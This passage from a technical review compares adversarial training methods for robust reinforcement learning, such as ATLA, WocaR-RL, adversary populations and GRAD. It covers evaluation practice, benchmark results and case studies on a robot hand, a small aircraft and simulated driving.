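
which accounts for how the perturbation will change with the policy. Finite differences reduce the second term to two extra backward passes, with no matrix to invert.

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later tested ERNIE against an attack that disturbs one team member and then the teammates that come to its aid. ERNIE's win rate averaged 43 per cent across six tasks, ranging from 17 to 93 per cent. The paper's own defence, WALL, did better than ERNIE both with and without attacks, though WALL had trained against this type of attack, which gave it an advantage under that attack.

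### Learning the observation adversary, or estimating its damage

A penalty on the network doesn't stop a policy from choosing dangerous routes. If a car drives along a cliff edge, a small position error can be dangerous however smooth its controller is. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) therefore train the observation adversary as a policy in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), alternates one PPO update of the control policy with one of the adversary. The adversary outputs a change to every observed variable, and the program clips it to the allowed size.

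Even when the adversary is frozen, the protagonist can't see the true state, so ATLA gives it a recurrent network with a memory of past observations. Adversarial training with this memory failed on Ant, where the adversary must choose 111 numbers at each step. The policy's reward under the worst attack was 716, compared with 33 without memory. The smoothness penalty alone scored 2,511, and combining it with adversarial training and memory scored 3,765. ATLA also needs extra simulation for the adversary, and some of its runs were erratic. On HalfCheetah, the version without memory scored 2,170 under attack, with a standard deviation of 2,097 between episodes.

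Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoid the second policy. Their method, WocaR-RL, computes the range of actions that the policy could output if someone changed the observation within the allowed distance. It then trains an extra critic on the target

y = r + γ min over â in that range of Q_worst(s′, â).

For example, suppose small changes to the observation can move a motor command anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the critic predicts returns of 80 and 90 at the two ends, varying linearly between them. The target uses the lowest value, 80. The policy maximises a weighted combination of this pessimistic value and the ordinary one, with a smoothness penalty that is stronger in states where a wrong action does more harm.

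The computed range includes every action that an attack could cause, and usually some that it could not. With an exact critic, Q_worst would therefore be a lower bound on the return under attack, but with a learned critic it may not be. The method also works against tampering with actions, where the range is the set of commands that the adversary can produce. It does not carry over to forces on the body, because a critic that takes only states and motor commands cannot predict their effect.

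The WocaR-RL paper compares these methods on HalfCheetah. PA-AD is a newer learned attack that first picks a direction to push the protagonist's action, then computes the change in observation that pushes it that way. PA-ATLA trains the protagonist against PA-AD. RADIAL is another penalty method.

| Method | No attack | ATLA's learned attack | PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 7,117 | −660 | −356 |
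| Smoothness penalty (SA-PPO) | 3,632 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| RADIAL | 4,724 | 3,253 | 2,674 |
| ATLA | 6,157 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| WocaR-RL | 6,032 | 5,365 | 4,269 |

The ATLA scores match those of the version with a memory and the smoothness penalty. That policy's worst score in its own paper was 4,806. Under PA-AD it scores 2,576, barely better than the penalty alone, so ATLA's large lead on this task was mostly against older attacks. WocaR-RL has the best score under both attacks in the table and needed half as many training steps as ATLA on three of the four robots. It is also the easiest of the learned-attack rivals to keep stable, since only one policy changes.

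### Several adversaries at once

An adversary whose policy is one Gaussian can learn to blow wind from the north or from the south, but it cannot keep the protagonist guessing between the two. A protagonist that learns to lean against the north wind may fall over when the wind stops. Vinitsky and colleagues address this with a population of n adversaries, each starting from different random weights. The program picks one at random for each episode, and the protagonist trains on

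max over θ, min over φ₁, …, φ_n, of (1/n) Σ_i J(θ, φ_i).

If every adversary found its best response, the average over the population would equal the worst case against a single adversary. Using a population therefore changes the course of training but not the ideal solution. It helps because, in practice, adversaries get stuck on different suboptimal attacks, so the protagonist has to cope with several attacks at once.

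Vinitsky and colleagues let their adversaries add as much as a quarter of the maximum command to each motor. To check for overfitting, they tested protagonists against adversaries from runs with different seeds. Protagonists trained against one adversary did well against it but badly against those from other runs, while protagonists trained against three did about as well against adversaries from other runs as against their own. The table gives average rewards over ten seeds on bodies with combinations of friction that no policy had trained on.

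| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Domain randomisation | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

The population of adversaries clearly helped on Hopper, helped somewhat on HalfCheetah and made no real difference on Ant. Domain randomisation did better on Ant and about equally well on Hopper, but it had the advantage of training on the relevant parameters. The extra adversaries added no running time, because the program could process them in one batch, but they shared a fixed number of simulator steps, so each learned from less data. On Hopper, results improved with up to three adversaries and then slowly declined as more were added.

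This is a small change for a program that already trains one adversary, and it has a reasonable chance of helping. Nobody has proved that it stops cycling, and Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for the benefit.

### Growing sets of policies

GRAD, the method that Liang and colleagues proposed in their 2023 paper, never discards an old opponent. It adapts policy space response oracles, a general technique for solving large games, and repeats four steps:

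1. Play every saved protagonist against every saved adversary and record the average returns in a table.
2. Compute the Nash equilibrium of that table, which gives each player a probability for each of its saved policies.
3. Train a new protagonist against adversaries drawn with these probabilities, and a new adversary against protagonists drawn in the same way.
4. Add both to the saved sets.

In the bracing game, suppose the sets start with a robot that braces left and an adversary that pushes from the left. The first round adds an adversary that pushes from the right, and the second adds a robot that braces right. In the table's equilibrium, both players now choose each side half the time. Simultaneous gradient steps circle this solution without reaching it. Each new policy trains against a frozen mixture of opponents, so training it is an ordinary one-player learning problem.

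The convergence proof assumes fixed-length episodes, a finite set of actions and nearly exact best responses. It doesn't cover the experiments, which used continuous actions. The proof relies on having only finitely many deterministic policies to add, but ten states and three actions already give 59,049. The method also produces a set of policies with probabilities, so the robot must draw one before each episode to get the protection of the equilibrium.

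To model disturbances that change gradually, such as wind, Liang and colleagues limited the change between consecutive steps to a fifth of the maximum disturbance, so a full reversal takes ten steps. Under such attacks on the observations, GRAD's average reward was 45 per cent higher than the strongest baseline's. Under attacks on Humanoid's actions, its lead was 40 per cent with the limit and 17 per cent without it.

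WocaR-RL did worse against these gradual attacks than against unrestricted ones. Since every gradual attack is also an unrestricted one, the unrestricted attackers had failed to find the worst case. GRAD's results are therefore a useful correction to WocaR-RL's earlier scores, even for engineers who don't plan to use GRAD.

GRAD's lead may partly reflect longer training. It trained for 10 million steps on the three easier robots, while its ATLA baselines trained for 2 million. The settings in WocaR-RL's paper imply about 5 million for ATLA on the same robots. Under physical changes, GRAD scored slightly higher than robust natural actor-critic on Walker (4,204 against 4,129) and led by more on Hopper (2,692 against 2,359). On HalfCheetah with the restricted actuator, GRAD scored 1,369, still a loss of 77 per cent.

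### The methods side by side

| Method | What it perturbs | Do a protagonist and an adversary learn together? | Extra computation | Known failures | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain randomisation | Physical parameters | No | Little per step, possibly longer training | Errors outside the ranges; a poor policy on HalfCheetah | Bounds on the transfer gap, for finite action sets |
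| Random forces | Forces on the body | No | Almost none | Brief pushes cancel out | None |
| Maximum entropy | Nothing directly; the policy randomises its own actions | No | Almost none | Little protection at a small entropy weight | Exact for certain reward changes; for physics, only with a modified reward |
| Robust Markov decision processes | Transition probabilities | No, the program solves for the worst model before each policy step | An inner optimisation at every step | Excessive caution with rectangular sets | Global optimum, if the inner loop is accurate enough |
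| M3DDPG | Other players' actions | No separate adversary, though other players may learn | One more critic gradient | Critic errors; too harsh for constant errors | None |
| Smoothness penalty (SA-MDP) | Observations | No | A search or a bound for each state | Lower nominal reward on HalfCheetah | A loose bound on the loss |
| ERNIE | Observations of a team | No, but several teammates learn | A short search and two more backward passes | Coordinated attacks such as Wolfpack | None for convergence |
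| ATLA | Observations | Yes | A second learner and its simulation | Ant without the penalty; newer attacks | None |
| WocaR-RL | Observations, or actions | No | An extra critic and bounds on the policy's output | Gradual attacks | A lower bound on return, if the critic is exact |
| Adversary populations | Actions | Yes, with several adversaries | Little time, but less data per adversary | No clear gain on Ant | None |
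| GRAD | Observations, actions or both | They take turns against frozen opponents | Two to five times the steps of its ATLA baselines | Slow; large loss with HalfCheetah's restricted actuator | Approximate Nash equilibrium, for finite actions and episodes |

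## Testing the trained policy, and what comparisons have found

A protagonist can do very well against the adversary it trained with and still be fragile. In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots with several robust methods. One of these, NR-MDP, uses an adversary that tampers with the motor commands. Its policies averaged 10,990 on HalfCheetah and 3,140 on Hopper against their own adversaries. The researchers also tested the method without an adversary, but with altered friction and body masses. Under the worst combinations, its policies averaged −819 on HalfCheetah and 6 on Hopper, below the −546 and 69 of ordinary TD3 policies.

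A protagonist can overfit to the adversary it trains against, as Vinitsky and colleagues also found. A high score against that adversary may only mean that the adversary was weak.

### A test in six steps

The choice of which saved policy to test should rest on separate conditions, so that the test results can't influence it. The test itself then goes as follows:

1. Measure the return with no adversary at the standard physical parameters, and count falls and broken safety limits as well.
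2. Freeze the protagonist and train at least five new adversaries against it from different random weights, with the full disturbance bound and no penalty on pushing. The lowest return is the one that counts.
3. Test disturbances and physical parameters outside the training range, including some that the adversary could not have imitated.
4. Train a control policy with random disturbances in place of the adversary, and put it through the same tests.
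5. Give every method the same computation, counting both players' simulator steps and the runs spent on tuning.
6. Repeat the training from different seeds, and report the score of every run along with an interval for the mean.

A policy that never worked can look robust if its nominal score is not reported. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) attacked trained policies by corrupting their observations. In a lunar lander game, the attacks raised the PPO policy's score by 28 to 47 per cent, because the policy was so poor that small perturbations acted as noise that helped it. On a highway task, another PPO policy scored the same to three decimal places under every attack and every defence. It probably did the same thing whatever it observed, so corrupting its observations would not have changed its behaviour.

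A policy can also do damage that the return doesn't show. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer. PPO with domain randomisation performed as well as a method designed for safety, at 99.6 per cent. But it never met the per-episode budget for keeping the arm's joints within their allowed limits, while the safety method met it in 84 per cent of episodes.

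The usual test for physical parameters is to run the policy on every combination of values in a grid. Taking the minimum over a large grid makes a policy look worse than it is. Suppose a grid has 1,000 cells, the true return is the same in all of them, and single episodes vary with a standard deviation of 100. With five episodes per cell, the lowest average will be about 145 below the true return by chance alone. Running fresh episodes in the worst cell removes this bias, as does running fresh episodes against the worst of several adversaries. Grids also grow quickly, and ten values for each of six parameters make a million cells. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) therefore searches for bad parameters with an evolutionary optimiser, and uses a grid search to check that the optimiser finds them.

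The random disturbances in the control experiment should match the adversary's in size, and using the same limits for both does not ensure this. An adversary often applies the maximum force, while a random force drawn uniformly between the limits has a root-mean-square size of only 58 per cent of the maximum.

A baseline without an adversary should get the same total computation as the adversarial method. If each player trains on its own million simulator steps, the baseline should get two million. A domain randomisation baseline should also be tuned. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared four widths of randomisation and found that a narrow range often improved transfer, while widening it further could undo the gain. An adversarial method that outperforms randomisation over one arbitrary range may therefore have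 beaten only a badly chosen baseline.

Training the new adversaries takes most of the test's computation. With five protagonists, five adversaries for each and 500,000 steps per adversary, the test takes 12.5 million steps, compared with 5 million to train the protagonists in a run the size of UACER's.

### When an attack fails

If the new adversaries do little harm, either the protagonist is robust or the adversaries learned badly. Freezing the protagonist gives each adversary a fixed target, but the adversary can still get stuck on a poor attack. Suppose each adversary independently has a 30 per cent chance of finding a serious weakness. One adversary will miss it 70 per cent of the time, five will all miss it 17 per cent of the time, and ten only 3 per cent. Varying the learning rates and methods also helps, because five copies of the same bad setup may all fail in the same way. *Robust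 Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) uses a large population of adversary configurations to make its tests more reliable.

Several checks can expose a weak attacker:

- Train it in the same way against an ordinary policy. If it can't hurt that policy either, its failure against the protagonist means little.
- Compare it with random disturbances within the same bound. An attacker that does less harm than chance has not learned its task.
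- Raise the bound until the adversary can overpower the motors. If the return does not collapse, something is wrong with the attack code.
- Double the training time. If the return is still falling, the attack was not finished.
- Try adversaries that trained against other protagonists. If one of them does more harm than the new adversaries, the new ones missed something.

A more elaborate attack is not necessarily stronger. In the lunar lander game, an attack that takes a single gradient step cut the score of a DQN policy by 21 per cent, while a ten-step attack cut it by 15 per cent. Mohan and colleagues suggest that one step is enough to cross a sensitive decision boundary. The step size may also contribute, because each of the ten steps covers only a tenth of the allowed distance. An attack that starts at the true observation therefore moves the full distance only if the gradient never changes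 sign. Both attacks also maximise a loss defined on the policy's output rather than directly minimising the return.

### Five runs or twenty

Suppose the final return varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 500. With n runs, the 95 per cent interval for the mean is

mean ± t × 500 / √n,

where t is 2.78 for five runs and 2.09 for twenty. The interval for the difference between two methods is wider, because both means are uncertain.

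| | 5 runs per method | 20 runs per method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval for one method's mean | ± 620 | ± 230 |
| Interval for the difference between two methods | ± 730 | ± 320 |
| Chance of detecting a true difference of 500 | 29% | 87% |

If one method averages 3,500 and another 3,000 over five runs each, the true difference could be from −230 to 1,230. With twenty runs each, that range narrows to between 180 and 820. Most papers on adversarial training use five to ten runs, and *Taming the Adversary* is unusual in using twenty.

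These formulas assume that the returns roughly follow a bell curve. Often they don't, because some runs succeed and others fail completely. If a method fails in 20 per cent of runs, there is a 33 per cent chance that five runs will all succeed and hide the problem, compared with 1 per cent for twenty runs. Reports should therefore include every run's score as well as the mean.

Extra test episodes can't replace extra training runs. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, each policy flew 1,000 test flights, enough to estimate that policy's average very precisely. But four policies from the same training setup had average maximum path errors of 10.65, 7.25, 8.17 and 9.18 m, and testing these four further would not show how a fifth would perform.

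### What the shared benchmarks have found

*RRLS* (Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite) is the most useful benchmark for ranking jointly trained adversaries. Zouitine and colleagues built all the methods on TD3, gave each one five million steps, and trained ten policies per task. Every task has three uncertain physical parameters, such as friction, torso mass and thigh mass. Each table entry below gives the return in the worst cell of the test grid, then the average over the grid.

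| Task | Ordinary TD3 | Domain randomisation | M2TD3 | RARL | NR-MDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | −124 / 2,600 | 20 / 7,501 | 2,323 / 5,577 | 960 / 4,651 | −745 / 4,198 |
| HalfCheetah | −546 / 2,351 | 2,211 / 6,170 | 2,032 / 4,001 | −212 / 207 | −819 / 1,389 |
| Hopper | 69 / 733 | 245 / 1,688 | 274 / 1,193 | 170 / 276 | 6 / 340 |
| HumanoidStandup | 64,577 / 100,533 | 64,887 / 110,940 | 71,901 / 109,598 | 67,822 / 104,765 | 48,318 / 92,972 |
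| Walker | 114 / 2,965 | 1,318 / 4,611 | 2,214 / 4,311 | 360 / 2,493 | 16 / 1,501 |
| Mean, with TD3 at 0 and M2TD3 at 1 | 0 / 0 | 0.52 / 1.68 | 1 / 1 | 0.33 / −0.30 | −0.58 / −0.58 |

M2TD3, RARL and NR-MDP all train an adversary alongside the protagonist, yet they ranked first, third and last of the five methods on worst-case performance, so joint training alone explains little of the difference. M2TD3's adversary varies the same physical parameters that the test varies, while NR-MDP's acts only through the motors.

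RARL beat ordinary TD3 in the worst case on every task, and clearly on all but HumanoidStandup, but it lost to domain randomisation on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. (The paper's text reverses this, naming those three tasks as the exceptions to domain randomisation's lead.) On the same three tasks, RARL's average return was lower than ordinary TD3's. Zouitine and colleagues describe this as an example of robust training producing policies of little practical use. The suite's RARL-style adversary can change physical parameters, as in Tanabe and colleagues' comparison, so these scores are probably also weak evidence about the original method.

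M2TD3's lead over domain randomisation is less secure than the ranking suggests. Given the published standard deviations, the lead is clear on Ant and suggestive on Walker, but could easily be chance on Hopper and HumanoidStandup. Domain randomisation was slightly ahead on HalfCheetah and had the best average score on all five tasks. The best worst-case score on Hopper was 274, about a tenth of what an ordinary policy scores at standard friction, so no method solved that task in any useful sense.

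*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers more than sixty tasks and can disturb observations, actions, rewards or the environment. Its published comparison did not include RARL. The nearest method was ATLA, which uses a learned adversary to disturb observations. On two robot-arm tasks, opening a door and lifting a block, ATLA was less robust than RSC, a method that rewrites parts of the training data to break misleading correlations. In both tasks, features such as position and colour changed together, which is the problem RSC addresses. The disturbances were also present during training, so the result doesn't measure how the policies cope with new disturbances.

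Gu and colleagues also used a large language model as the attacker. It read the task description, the current state and the reward, and returned a false observation. This attack harmed a PPO policy more than the appropriate control, uniform noise drawn from the same range.

The newest comparison, Chen and colleagues' *RobustRLlib* (October 2026), contains 17 robust methods, including RARL and ATLA, and six standard ones. The main comparison tested 20 of these methods under 220 kinds of perturbation, with five training seeds. On a scale where 100 is a fixed reference return for each task, the robust methods led the standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest perturbations, but by only 5.1 under the most severe, where an engineer would most need robustness.

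In Chen and colleagues' comparison, ATLA with a smoothness penalty, which trains the adversary jointly with the policy, was the strongest robust method among those that learn by interacting with a simulator. It led on both corrupted observations and corrupted actions, although it was not designed for corrupted actions. SAC with domain randomisation performed best under changes in dynamics and delays in executing commands, ahead of RARL. But RARL ran on PPO and TRPO, so part of the gap may be due to SAC. Chen and colleagues also gave each method its own recommended training budget instead of equal computation.

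Later tests combined several disturbances at once, as a real robot would meet them. The strongest methods fell below half of their nominal scores. On Hopper, delay alone reduced the score by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot that reacts late falls over. Few papers on adversarial training test delays.

These libraries are still new. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) notes that *RRLS* and *Robust Gymnasium* have had limited adoption, so most published scores still come from each team's own tests.

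### A robot hand

Jian and colleagues tested adversarial training on real hardware in 2020. A three-fingered robot claw had to turn an object by 180 degrees while they added a disturbance of adjustable strength to its joint commands. They trained the policies in simulation with SAC, at a disturbance strength of 0.6, and transferred them to the claw without further training. The table gives success rates over 50 attempts.

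| Disturbance | Policy | Strength 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Adversarial training | 100% | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| Random | Ordinary SAC | 100% | 88% | 82% | 38% |
| Learned adversary | Adversarial training | 100% | 86% | 4% | 2% |
| Learned adversary | Ordinary SAC | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The improvement under strong random noise is large, and it came with no loss of performance when there was no disturbance. Against the learned adversary, the protection disappeared soon after the adversary's strength passed the training level. The protagonist had trained against this same adversary, so even the 86 per cent may overstate its robustness. Jian and colleagues appear to have trained only one policy of each kind, and they didn't train SAC with random noise. The experiment thus shows that some exposure to disturbances helps on a real robot, but not that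 the disturbances must come from a learned adversary.

In the two-arm block task, which existed only in simulation, the interfering arm sometimes pushed the block off the table. The adversarially trained policy succeeded about 50 per cent of the time and ordinary SAC about 30 per cent. When the second arm moved at random, ordinary SAC did slightly better.

### A small aircraft

The aircraft study, published in October 2025, includes a control group of policies trained with random changes instead of an adversary, which the robot-hand study lacks. The adversary changes six aerodynamic coefficients of a simulated 4.9 kg aircraft, within limits on size and speed of change taken from flight data, and the random changes stay within the same limits. All the policies flew figure-of-eight paths in wind and turbulence. The test adversary had trained against a separate, conventionally designed controller.

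| Training | Iterations | Mean path error of each policy (m) | Maximum path error, averaged (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 100 | 4.58, 4.37, 4.73, 5.34 | 8.50 |
| Random | 500 | 5.31, 4.51, 4.77, 5.15 | 8.81 |
| Adversarial | 100 | 5.65, 5.05, 5.62, 7.01 | 10.85 |
| Adversarial | 500 | 4.45, 4.22, 4.05, 4.12 | 6.46 |

The adversary made the policies worse when training was short, but the policies trained against it for longer were the best of the four groups. Their mean error was 0.73 m lower than that of the random group with equal iterations, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.2 to 1.3 m. Compared with the better random group, which had 100 iterations, the interval is −0.1 to 1.2 m, which includes zero. The evidence is stronger for the largest errors, where each of the four adversarial policies did better than all eight random ones.

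Adversarial training also used twice as many simulator steps per iteration, but that probably doesn't explain the result, since the random group gained no accuracy from five times more training. The size of the changes is a bigger concern. The learned adversary tends to stay at its limits, while random changes are usually smaller, so stronger random changes might have done as well. The test adversary was trained against another controller, so it isn't known how the policies would perform against an adversary trained against them.

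A single policy with 1,000 iterations was then compared with the conventional controller. Under adversarial changes, the policy's mean error was 2.77 m, against 5.96 m for the conventional controller. Under random changes, the errors were 2.29 m and 4.98 m. No real aircraft flew in the study, and the paper lists flight tests as future work.

### Cars in generated traffic

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) applies the idea to driving, in a method called ADV-0. The adversary controls another road user. A pretrained traffic model proposes several paths for it, and the program estimates the return Ĵ that the driving policy would earn against each. It then picks path k with probability

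exp(−Ĵ_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(−Ĵ_j / τ).

A low temperature τ favours the most harmful path. The traffic model also learns during training. The program compares pairs of paths and adjusts the model to make the more harmful path in each pair more likely, with a penalty for departing from realistic traffic. This method avoids training the adversary with policy gradients, which the paper describes as unstable in this setting.

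The scenarios came from real driving logs, replayed in the MetaDrive simulator. The table gives crash rates as percentages, averaged over six learning algorithms with five seeds each. CAT and SAGE are rival methods for generating dangerous traffic.

| Trained against | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Heuristic attacks | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded traffic | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
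| Heuristic attacks | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 | 27.9 |
| ADV-0, traffic model fixed | 16.7 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 27.0 | 23.9 | 25.8 |
| ADV-0, traffic model learning | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 24.0 |

This is a good test design because it tests each policy against attacks it never trained on. ADV-0's policies crashed less often under CAT's attacks than CAT's own policies did, and they also crashed less in ordinary recorded traffic. But about three-quarters of the drop in crashes came from choosing harmful paths from a fixed traffic model. Training that model accounted for the rest of the drop and nearly half of the gain in return.

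The test did not use the strongest available attacks. The returns in the ADV-0 column match those reported elsewhere in the paper for the fixed traffic model, and the learning model lowered the best policies' return further, from 44.6 to 43.5. The program also estimates returns from cached drives instead of simulating each candidate. In a check with 12,800 simulated drives, the policy's return was 29.9 on the paths the program chose and 27.6 on the paths found by full simulation.

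The paper supplements these results with a lower bound on real-world return, which subtracts

√2 γ V_max / (1 − γ) × √(average KL divergence)

from the return under attack. V_max is the largest possible value, and the divergence measures how far the adversary has moved from the original traffic model. At γ = 0.99 the factor in front of the square root is 140 V_max, so the bound says something only if the divergence is below about 0.00005. The better evidence on realism comes from a set of rare, dangerous situations found in the driving logs. With other cars reacting to the policy, ADV-0's policies had near misses in 63 per cent of these situations, compared with 83 per cent for CAT and 90 per cent for training on recorded traffic alone.
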